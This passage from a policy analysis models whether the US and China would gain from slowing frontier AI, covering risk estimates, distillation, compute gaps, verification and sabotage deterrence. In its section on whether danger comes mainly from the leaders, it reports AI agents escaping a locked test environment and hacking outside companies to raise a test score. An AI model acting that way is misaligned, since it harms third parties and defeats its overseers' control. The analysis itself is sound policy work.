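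Unlike governments, the students also all knew that the threshold existed and had the same information about it. If one government thinks the danger begins with the next generation of models and another thinks it will never begin, a larger loss motivates only the first. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when uncertainty is wide, countries need a separate penalty for free-riding, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

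### What do people actually believe?

Governments seldom publish a probability of catastrophe, so analysts have to infer their views from what leaders say. On 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders his government opposed any form of robust regulation. His condition about China concerns the payoff from the race, not the risk of catastrophe, so his estimate of that risk may have changed less than his tone.

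Some people who work on AI are far more alarmed. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who puts the risk of human extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These are two individuals, and people with extreme views attract more attention. *Pacing the frontier*, a July 2026 statement from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, is a broader sign of concern inside the industry. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lists the statement among its references.

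Experts also worry about different things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts chose, from 24 kinds of harm, the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Only 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. The concentration of power came next at 24%, and 22% chose dangerous capabilities in AI systems. Two governments could be equally worried about AI and still want to restrain different kinds of it.

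In the best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people attending an event at Harvard, whose mean answer beforehand was 50.5%. People who go to a talk on AI risk are probably more worried than the general public, so this figure is not a reliable measure of public opinion.

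Company leaders have also described the risk as high. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a figure of 20% in 2023.

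Professional forecasters have given much lower estimates. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. The two groups had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but neither changed its estimates much.

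The table applies some of these figures to the five-actor example, as if all five actors shared the same estimate.

| Shared estimate | Who gave a similar figure | Smallest profitable coalition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Median superforecaster | None |
| 3% | Median AI specialist in the tournament | None |
| 5% | Median AI researcher | A and B |
| 16% | Mean of AI researchers | A alone or B alone |
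| 50% | Irving | A, B or C alone |
| 70% | Williams | A, B, C or D alone |

Estimates of the risk vary so widely that k could be as low as 1, or no coalition could be worthwhile. But the example uses an invented cost of 3.5 and treats each developer's danger as a fixed share of the total. Someone who puts the risk at 70% may believe that any single developer could cause the catastrophe. In that case k could be close to the number of developers, as in a weakest-link problem, and greater worry would make a small coalition look less useful.

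The figures also measure different risks. Some are for extinction and others for any catastrophe, which Roussel and colleagues consider much more likely. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that survey respondents estimate the overall chance of disaster, including futures in which countries cooperate to prevent it. A government weighing an agreement needs to know the chance without cooperation, which is presumably higher. It also needs to know how far the agreement would lower that chance, which none of these surveys covered.

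### Real doubt and bargaining

The five-actor example shows how much an actor could gain by understating its risk estimate. Suppose B really believes the risk is 5%, like everyone else. If it says so, it can form a pair with A and gain 0.5. If it claims to believe 2% and the others accept this, A and C will pay it 1.7 to join them, for a total gain of 2.7. Or A may give up on B and recruit C, D and E, in which case B gains 3.5 without holding back. But if the others do neither, B gains nothing.

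Worried actors also have reasons to misstate their risk estimates. In the case where A puts the risk at 2% and B at 8%, B may want to understate its estimate, because A can demand more if it knows how worried B is. A company might instead exaggerate the risk to make its products sound powerful or to encourage rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

Actors' spending is harder to fake than their statements. A developer that dismisses the danger in public but pays for strict containment in its own labs probably thinks the danger is greater than it admits. It is harder to tell what a developer believes when it warns of a 20% chance of catastrophe and keeps racing. It may be insincere, but it may also think that its rivals would take its place if it stopped, or that it is safer than they are.

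This distinction matters because evidence can change the mind of a sincere sceptic but will not move a bluffer, who already has that evidence. The other parties can call a bluff only if they are willing to let the agreement fail.

### Warning incidents and shared tests

Many people expect a serious but survivable AI accident to bring governments together, and in the five-actor example it could. If an incident raised B's risk estimate from 2% to 5%, A and B would again be a profitable pair without C or payments.

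Tan doubts that a warning accident would help, because in that model fear of a worse catastrophe does not slow the race and may speed it up. Tan expects a warning to help only if it is severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, through liability for unsafe deployment or a shared prize. How people interpret the accident may therefore decide whether it helps. Sceptics move closer to the worried if people blame AI in general, but both sides have more reason to go first if each blames the other's carelessness.

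Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested warnings on 240 people in groups of six. Each player began with $40 and could pay up to $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below a threshold, players lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through the game, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

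| What players knew | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 halfway | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 halfway | 61% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, while the vaguer one had no effect. But with only ten groups in each version, the rise from 42% to 61% could be chance. Everyone in the game also received the same warning and had reason to trust it, which may not be the case when one company investigates an AI accident in private.

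Shared tests of AI models could give both sides a warning they accept, and can make an agreement profitable even before anyone changes their mind. Suppose AI is either dangerous, with a 6% chance of catastrophe, or completely safe. A thinks the chance that it is dangerous is five in six, so A's overall risk estimate is 5%. B thinks the chance is one in three, so B's estimate is 2%. They cannot agree to hold back now, but they can agree to do so if a reliable test finds that AI is dangerous. If it does, restraint by the pair would be worth 4.8 to each and cost each 3.5. Before the test, A expects to gain about 1.1 from this agreement and B about 0.4, with no payment between them.

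The offer also helps show whether a government that says AI is safe believes it. A sincere sceptic expects the test to find nothing, and so to give up little by signing. A government that refuses even a conditional promise may be more worried than it claims, though it may simply distrust the people running the test. Both sides would have to agree in advance on what counts as a dangerous result, and the test would have to detect the danger while there was still time to stop.

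## Could the United States secure a slowdown alone?

Shared tests and payments between governments matter only if an agreement needs at least two governments. If the United States would gain by slowing its own developers regardless of what China did, the smallest profitable coalition would have one member (k = 1), and the United States could begin without a treaty.

*America First*, an August 2026 essay in the newsletter MTS Live, argues that the United States could secure a slowdown alone. American AI companies warn that China would overtake them if they slowed down, but they also complain that Chinese companies keep up by copying American models. If Chinese progress depends on copying, slower American progress should slow China too.

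In this kind of copying, called distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and uses the answers to train its own model to respond similarly.

For American restraint to be enough, three things have to be true:

- Chinese developers depend on distillation, so they would slow down if American models stopped improving.
- China continues to have much less computing power, so it cannot make up the loss through its own research.
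- Most of the danger comes from the leading developers, so slowing them removes most of the risk.

The essay's author admits that the argument is speculation with little data behind it.

### How much do Chinese developers learn from American models?

The most detailed accusations come from Anthropic. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the American think tank SCSP, collects them. Anthropic says four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts for at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes more than 28.8 million of these exchanges to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of the model's release.

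These are one company's allegations against its competitors. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies these allegations support, and in July it urged Washington to tighten export controls (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

Even if the counts are right, they do not measure how much the exchanges helped. Alibaba had more than eight times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but in July Moonshot released Kimi K3, probably the most capable Chinese model at the time. Moonshot may have copied other American models, or copied Claude without Anthropic noticing.

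The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude clearly explained part of K3's performance, but nowhere near all of it. K3 was also unusually large, and its preliminary score on Epoch AI's capability index was in line with the existing trend for Chinese models. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the testing company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance only by distillation.

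Chinese developers have developed their own methods. In 2024, for example, DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, a design that reduces the memory a model needs while running. *America First* itself credits Chinese laboratories with several techniques that are now central to American models.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of China's progress comes from American models. *America First* relies on a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech, and its author did not know how confident Leech was. SCSP points out that test scores cannot settle the question. The American lead on Epoch AI's index shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. Either distillation or good Chinese engineering could have narrowed the lead.

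Better evidence of how much China relies on American technology may come soon. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Washington and the American laboratories moved to stop Chinese developers from using smuggled chips, renting chips abroad and training on the outputs of American models. Parekh expects the American lead to grow to nine months, from between three and six. If it does, Chinese developers were relying on American technology, but it will be hard to tell whether they needed the chips or the outputs more.

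### Will the compute gap last?

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined satellite images of Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated its power capacity from its cooling equipment and its number of chips from Huawei's sales. They concluded that it had as much computing power as about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% chance of the figure being between 36,000 and 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Horinger will probably remain far behind it until at least 2028.

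The gap between the United States and China is smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for a larger American lead, cites an estimate of eleven to one if the United States tightens its restrictions.

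China is much further behind in making chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

But China can also get computing power from abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided roughly a third of China's computing power up to the end of 2025. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports a forecast that the foreign computing power China rents will grow from the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Legal sales could matter even more. If the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, that would exceed what China could make for itself until at least 2028, according to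 the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The gap will therefore probably last for several years, but only if the United States keeps restricting China's access to foreign computing power.

Having less computing power slows a laboratory's research but does not stop it. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability. The gain in speed is smaller than the advantage in chips because researchers cannot run every experiment at once. On this estimate, a Chinese laboratory with nothing left to copy would advance at about half the American pace.

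### What would a two-year American pause do?

Distillation can bring a follower close to the model it copies but helps it much less to go beyond that model. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and the United States stops improving its models for two years. The existing American models remain available, so Chinese developers keep copying them and catch up in six months. After that, they have to rely on their own research.

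The table shows how far ahead of the American models they would be after two years, in months of progress at today's pace. In the last column, the United States also blocks all copying from the first day.

| Chinese speed without copying, compared with today | Chinese lead if copying continues | Chinese lead if the US blocks copying |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 months | 18 months |
| 50% | 9 months | 6 months |
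| 20% | 3.6 months | None |
| 0% | None | None |

Without a pause, the frontier would advance by 24 months. If Chinese developers can progress at half their present speed on their own, the pause delays the frontier by 15 months, or by 18 if the United States blocks copying. That is a large delay for one country to achieve, but China would be ahead at the end.

Anthropic describes distillation as Chinese free-riding on American research, and *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk 2026) uses the same term. If the United States paused, China could free-ride on American restraint instead, but the more it had depended on copying, the less it could gain from the pause.

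*America First* suggests that the United States could keep its lead by slowing the release of new abilities while American companies continue to improve their models internally. Chinese developers would then have nothing new to copy. But slowing releases protects people only if the danger begins when a company releases a model.

### Does the danger come mainly from the leaders?

Recent accidents show that harm can begin before a model is released. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Parrack notes that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. The Hugging Face attack involved an internal model, so slower releases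 would not have prevented it.

The most capable developers are the first to face the dangers of each new ability. While American developers lead, their restraint can postpone the loss of control over a system more powerful than today's.

It does much less to reduce the misuse of abilities that American models already have, because Chinese developers can reproduce them within months and often publish the weights. Their safeguards also tend to be weaker. Anthropic cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. In 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results.

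These figures are also a reason to avoid a long pause. If Chinese developers overtook American ones, they would be the first to face the new dangers, and on current evidence they would be less careful than American developers.

### Would a pause surrender the lead?

David Sacks, a technology adviser to the White House, thinks even regulation short of a pause could make the United States lose the AI race. After the release of Kimi K3, he wrote that if the United States slowed itself down with rules, other countries would not follow them, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours more regulation than Sacks does, told ChinaTalk after the release of DeepSeek's R1 that it was "absolutely correct" to say China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down.

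When employees of AI companies called for government help in pacing AI, other critics replied that the industry could stop the work itself, The AI Daily Brief reported. Any company is free to slow down today, but its American rivals would overtake it long before a Chinese one did. A federal law would avoid that problem because it can bind every American developer. The k of 1 in this argument therefore refers to the United States as a country, not to any of its companies.

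Sacks's objection is strongest if Chinese developers can keep up their present speed on their own. In that case, a two-year pause would leave the United States 18 months behind. The objection is much weaker for a pause shorter than the American lead, since China would still be behind when the pause ended.

### What could a lead buy?

Amodei proposed a compromise in the same interview. If the United States had a two-year lead, it might spend six months of it making its own systems safe and still be well in front. Leopold Aschenbrenner had written something similar in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, saying that every month of lead would matter for safety.

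The lead is now much shorter than two years. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The table applies Amodei's proportion, a quarter of the lead, to several estimates. It also shows how long American companies could work at half speed before China caught up, if Chinese developers kept their present pace.

| Lead | Source of the figure | Full stop using a quarter of the lead | Time at half speed before the lead is gone |
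|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Parekh's low estimate, before the November measures | 3 weeks | 6 months |
| 6 months | Wang's low estimate | 6 weeks | 1 year |
| 9 months | Wang's high estimate | 10 weeks | 1½ years |
| 24 months | Anthropic's best case for 2028 | 6 months | 4 years |

Six to ten weeks is enough to investigate an accident or repeat a set of safety tests, but probably not to solve a hard research problem, such as how to tell whether a very capable model is deceiving its developers. A year at half speed would give researchers more time, though capabilities would keep growing.

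Parrack argues that slowing down may set the United States back less than estimated. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose little time overall. Parrack also considers the American advantage in computing power more valuable than a few months' lead in research. Even with models of equal quality, the United States could run about nine times as many copies as China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the advantage in computing power at about ten to one.

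More computing power could also help the United States rebuild a lead it had used up by slowing down. If American research is 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, the lead grows by nearly half a month for every month of work at full speed, so rebuilding a six-month lead would take about 13 months. But this works only if Chinese developers cannot copy American advances. Parrack warns that they could erase much or all of the lead overnight by stealing a model, and recommends using a slowdown to improve security at American laboratories.

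### Would the United States gain by acting alone?

Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that the chance of catastrophe is 5% and that the United States would lose 100 from a catastrophe and 3.5 from restraint. Suppose also that American developers cause half the risk. If Chinese developers are fully independent of American ones, an American pause is worth 2.5 to the United States, so k is more than 1. If the pause also halves the danger from China, it removes 75% of the risk and is worth 3.75. The United States then gains by acting alone, which makes the two countries a privileged group.

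The margin is only 0.25, and fear of losing the race could easily erase it. Because a quarter of the race is still open to Chinese developers, any race payoff above 1 makes the pause unprofitable. A government that put the risk at 10% would value the pause at 7.5 and could accept a race payoff of up to 16. President Trump's public statements suggest that he puts the risk far below either estimate.

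A short pause is easier to justify because it gives China no chance to get ahead. With a lead of six to nine months, the United States could pause for that long even if Chinese developers continued at full speed. If they could go only half as fast and the United States blocked copying, it could pause for 12 to 18 months. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that the crucial period will fall in 2027 and 2028, while Chinese chipmakers are still catching up, so a pause of this length could take place during that period.

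For that period, the United States may well be able to reduce the risk of losing control of a new frontier system without anyone's agreement. A longer pause would depend on what China did after catching up. No American pause would withdraw the Chinese models whose weights are already public.

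## Do the United States and China together form a profitable coalition?

A long American pause fails if China keeps going. If China paused too, neither country would have to fear the other pulling ahead. For now, no other country is close enough to take their place, so the pair is the obvious candidate for a two-member coalition (k = 2).

### How much of the risk do they control?

All of the roughly ten companies at or near the frontier are American or Chinese. The two countries' share of computing power is lower, at about 82% of what the world has added since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Their share of the risk is probably between 82% and 100%, because no other country has yet used its computing power to build a frontier model.

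Suppose, as before, that the chance of catastrophe is 5%, that each country would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and that each gives up 3.5 by exercising restraint. If the pair controls 95% of the risk, restraint by both is worth 4.75 to each, so each has a net gain of 1.25. Outsiders could still take over the race. The table shows the largest race payoff at which the pair at least breaks even.

| Share of the risk the pair controls | Largest race payoff if the risk is 5% | Largest race payoff if the risk is 10% |
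|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 12 |
| 82% | 3 | 26 |
| 90% | 10 | 55 |
| 95% | 25 | 120 |

For a coalition of the United States and China, the race payoff is only what the two would lose to third countries, which neither has much reason to fear today. They fear each other, and that fear disappears if both hold back. A high race payoff can therefore rule out restraint by the United States alone while hardly affecting whether the two profit together. It has a much larger effect on whether one of them would cheat.

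Outsiders would keep developing AI, though. A French or Korean company could hire idle researchers and build on the Chinese models whose weights are already public. It would also need less computing power over time. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the amount needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate it falls 64-fold in four years, so a data centre too small to matter now could matter then. Once the pair's share of the risk fell below 70%, their coalition would no longer be profitable at a risk of 5%, even with no race payoff.

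### The case that restraint pays for both

Katzke and Futerman make this case in *The Manhattan Trap*, named after proposals for an American crash programme modelled on the one that built the atomic bomb. They argue that such a race would increase the risk of war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and the erosion of liberal democracy.

If countries race because the first to build superintelligence could dominate all others, a country that saw itself losing would also have a motive to attack before its rival finished. Suppose the race brings a 1% chance of a war that would lower each country's payoff by 100. Ending the race would remove that risk, raising each country's expected gain from the pact by 1.0, from 1.25 to 2.25.

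The threat to democracy makes winning the race to superintelligence less valuable. A superintelligence controlled by a few officials or executives would give them power that courts and elections might be unable to check, which could leave most citizens of the winning country worse off too.

The argument can persuade only a government that believes superintelligence is near and would be decisive. A government that sees AI as an ordinary industry expects neither domination nor extinction, so it sees no trap to escape and will compete for the usual commercial reasons.

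Analysts who spoke to ABC News after the September summit accepted that an extinction event would devastate both countries, but disagreed about how likely one was. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said both sides wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, ABC News, 2026).

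### Who gives up the lead?

The United States has more to lose from stopping the race because it is ahead. Suppose the winner would gain 10 and the loser would lose 10, and the United States has a 70% chance of winning. The United States then expects to gain 4 from the race, and China expects to lose 4. A pact that cancelled the race would leave the United States 2.75 worse off and China 5.25 better off.

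Together they would still gain 2.5, so China could offer concessions worth between 2.75 and 5.25. One concession might be more reliable shipments of rare earths, which the United States has been asking for. Without concessions, the United States would refuse if it put its chance of winning above about 56%.

Even if concessions made the coalition profitable for both countries, one might reject it because the other would gain more. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states turn down profitable deals for this reason. If concessions left the United States 0.5 ahead and China 2.0 ahead, an American government that subtracted more than a third of the 1.5 difference from its own gain would still reject the deal.

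The two countries could instead slow down at the same rate, but this would preserve the American lead, which China may find hard to accept. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in September that a fair relationship meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, as Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A proposal to slow down has to resolve this dispute or avoid it.

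Domestic politics also makes a pact harder for the United States to join. Trump told reporters in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins". To join one, he would have to explain to voters why the country should stop trying to win. If Trump puts the risk of catastrophe at 3% or less, the pact cannot be worth 3.5 to the United States in this example, whatever China offers to limit.

### Chinese views of a slowdown

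Chinese leaders have endorsed human control of AI more readily than slower development. At the September summit, Xi Jinping said that the two countries compete in AI but "have even more reasons to cooperate", according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). Xi also spoke of keeping AI under human control and using it for people's well-being. These statements do not commit China to training smaller models or releasing them later.

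Chinese officials also raise the concern about control in domestic policy. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which standards officials revised in September 2025, includes the possibility that AI will escape human control. But the government also wants AI used throughout the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 90% adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2030. A limit on training more powerful models would interfere with that plan much less than a limit on using existing models.

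In June, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai examined a proposal by Anthropic, an American company, that frontier laboratories in several countries be able to slow down or pause together if each could verify what the others were doing. Their paper, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), raises practical objections. Companies can train models secretly in private data centres, and outsiders can hardly detect a better algorithm. Several generations of AI might appear while diplomats negotiated, and any agreement would leave out thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source developers.

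The last objection is weaker against a coalition of the two governments than against a worldwide pause. Start-ups that cannot reach the frontier add little to the risk, and each government could regulate those in its own territory.

The Fudan analysis also questions Anthropic's motives. Three days before the proposal, the company had filed confidentially to go public, and a pause could protect its position by making it harder for newcomers to catch up. Asia Times (2026) reported similar suspicion of Washington's interest in talks, with Chinese state media and commentators saying the Trump administration wanted them because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. A Chinese official who believes this will see an offer of mutual restraint as a sign that racing is working.

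### What would an agreement limit?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, has drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the two countries. The draft, by Scher and colleagues, is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would

- ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, and monitor runs above 10²²
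- put every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a facility that inspectors can monitor
- ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.

The rule on clusters helps enforce the rule on training. At about 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need roughly five years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, so a group that stayed just below the size limit could not quickly train a forbidden model.

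These limits are very strict. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times as many calculations as they allow. People could keep using today's models, but nobody could train a new one at a similar scale. Such an agreement costs more than pacing. At a risk of 5%, a pair that controls 95% of the danger avoids a loss only if restraint costs each country 4.75 or less. At a risk of 10%, the maximum is 9.5.

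The ban on research exists because a fixed limit on calculations weakens as methods improve. If researchers kept halving the computing power they needed every eight months, after four years a legal training run could do what takes 6.4 × 10²⁵ calculations today, about three times as many as GPT-4 used. Research is harder for inspectors to monitor than chips, so enforcing the ban would depend heavily on whistleblowers, interviews with known researchers, and spying.

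Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

Other states could join the coalition. Those that refused would have trouble getting AI chips, and if one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. Whether two powers are entitled to impose such terms on everyone else is a separate question from whether they would benefit from doing so.

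At today's level of danger, the United States and China might not benefit from doing much about the risk from outsiders. If outsiders cause 5% of the total risk, removing that share is worth only 0.25 to each country, so together they would spend at most 0.5 on persuading or policing the rest of the world. If the outsiders' share grew to 20%, they could spend up to 2.0. The coalition could therefore start with two members and a modest enforcement budget, but it would have to do more as the technology spread.

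### How sure must each side be?

Suppose each country causes 47.5% of the risk and outsiders cause the rest. If one cheats while the other holds back, the cheater still benefits from its partner's restraint, avoids the burden of restraining itself, and may get ahead of its partner in the race. The partner bears the burden of restraint but gets only half the protection it would get if both held back.

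| What the cheat gains, and its partner loses, in the race | Confidence in the partner needed to join | Chance of being caught needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 40 | 97% | 97% |

The two percentages match because the partner loses exactly what the cheating country gains. The last column assumes that a country caught cheating loses the pact and keeps no lead, which requires inspectors to catch it early.

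Inspectors would first need to find the chips. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not exactly what is inside. The top of Cottier and Bye's satellite-based estimate for Horinger was nearly four times the bottom. That uncertainty could hide enough chips for a large training run, so inspectors would need to go inside and compare what they found with manufacturers' records.

The United States and China then have to check what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a method in which each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors could pick pieces of the record at random, repeat the calculations, and see whether they produced the same snapshots. If inspectors did this in a sealed facility that both countries trusted, they would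 not need to take the model away or learn how it worked.

Random checks can be effective even if inspectors examine very little of the work. If a forbidden project makes up 1% of the recorded work, rerunning 300 randomly chosen pieces gives a 95% chance of finding at least one piece of it. That would deter a country that would gain 10 by cheating, but not one that would gain 40. The method fails if the forbidden work runs on undeclared chips.

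Undeclared chips are a serious problem in China because so much of its computing power has come from smuggled chips. The Chinese government may not know where they all are, so an honest declaration could look false.

Assessments of verification as a whole are cautiously favourable. In 2025, Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology. The same year, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Because the layers overlap, anyone cheating would have to defeat several of them. Baker and colleagues warned that engineers had yet to build or properly test many of the devices.

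Military work is even harder to inspect. As the Fudan researchers point out, the US Department of Defense announced agreements in May to use AI from eight American companies on its classified networks. Neither government is likely to give the other's inspectors access to such systems.

### Sabotage instead of consent

If the two countries cannot agree to hold back, each might still deter the other with the threat of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, described this in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state would not try to dominate the world with AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

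The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference, such as corrupting a training run, and escalate to open cyberattacks and then to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat already exists because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. They want governments to make the threat more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities, and allowing some inspections.

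MAIM does not need a profitable coalition, because it requires no agreement. But a threat has to meet much the same standard as an inspection, and the rival must destroy the project in time as well as discover it. If each step has a 90% chance of success, the combined chance is 81%, which is too low to deter a country that would gain 10.

Discovery may be the weakest point. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that states could see a rival's progress clearly enough or stop it reliably enough. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but the last step to superintelligence might be a better algorithm running in a data centre that had been there for years. A government that attacked whenever it was unsure could start a war over an ordinary product.

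Destroying a data centre may also only delay a rival, since the researchers and their ideas would survive and the rival could build the next one underground. Bombing a nuclear power's most valuable industrial site is so dangerous that the threat is believable only from a government convinced that its rival's success would be worse. A president who considers fears of AI a hoax would not take that risk. MAIM therefore depends on mostly the same beliefs as the *Manhattan Trap* argument, and two governments that held those beliefs would have good reason to try an agreement first.

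The threat is more useful as a backstop to an agreement. It gives a member a way to respond to a partner's cheating other than resuming the race, and inspections make a mistaken attack less likely.

### What have the two governments agreed?

The United States and China have talked about AI before. Their leaders agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to hold a dialogue, and officials held the first round in May 2024, according to a Fudan University review of the talks. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

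Trump and Xi restarted the process in Beijing in May 2026 by agreeing to launch a dialogue between their governments, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman's remarks reported by The Standard. The two sides planned talks for mid-September, the first devoted exclusively to AI since Trump returned to office (Chen, 2026, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). Bessent then met Chinese officials the weekend before the next summit and pressed for an incident channel.

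After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, China published a list of eight "deliverables and understandings". Under the seventh, the two countries established an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", set the next exchange for November, and promised a bilateral channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, 2026, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*).

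The White House fact sheet lists the same two items as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, which here covers AI in general and not only systems far beyond human ability, but the Chinese list still uses "AI". Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

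Around 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue now existed and that the two countries were still establishing the channel, Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its account fits the September texts.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published on the Chinese State Council's website, they agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. In Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account, Trump listed superintelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation.

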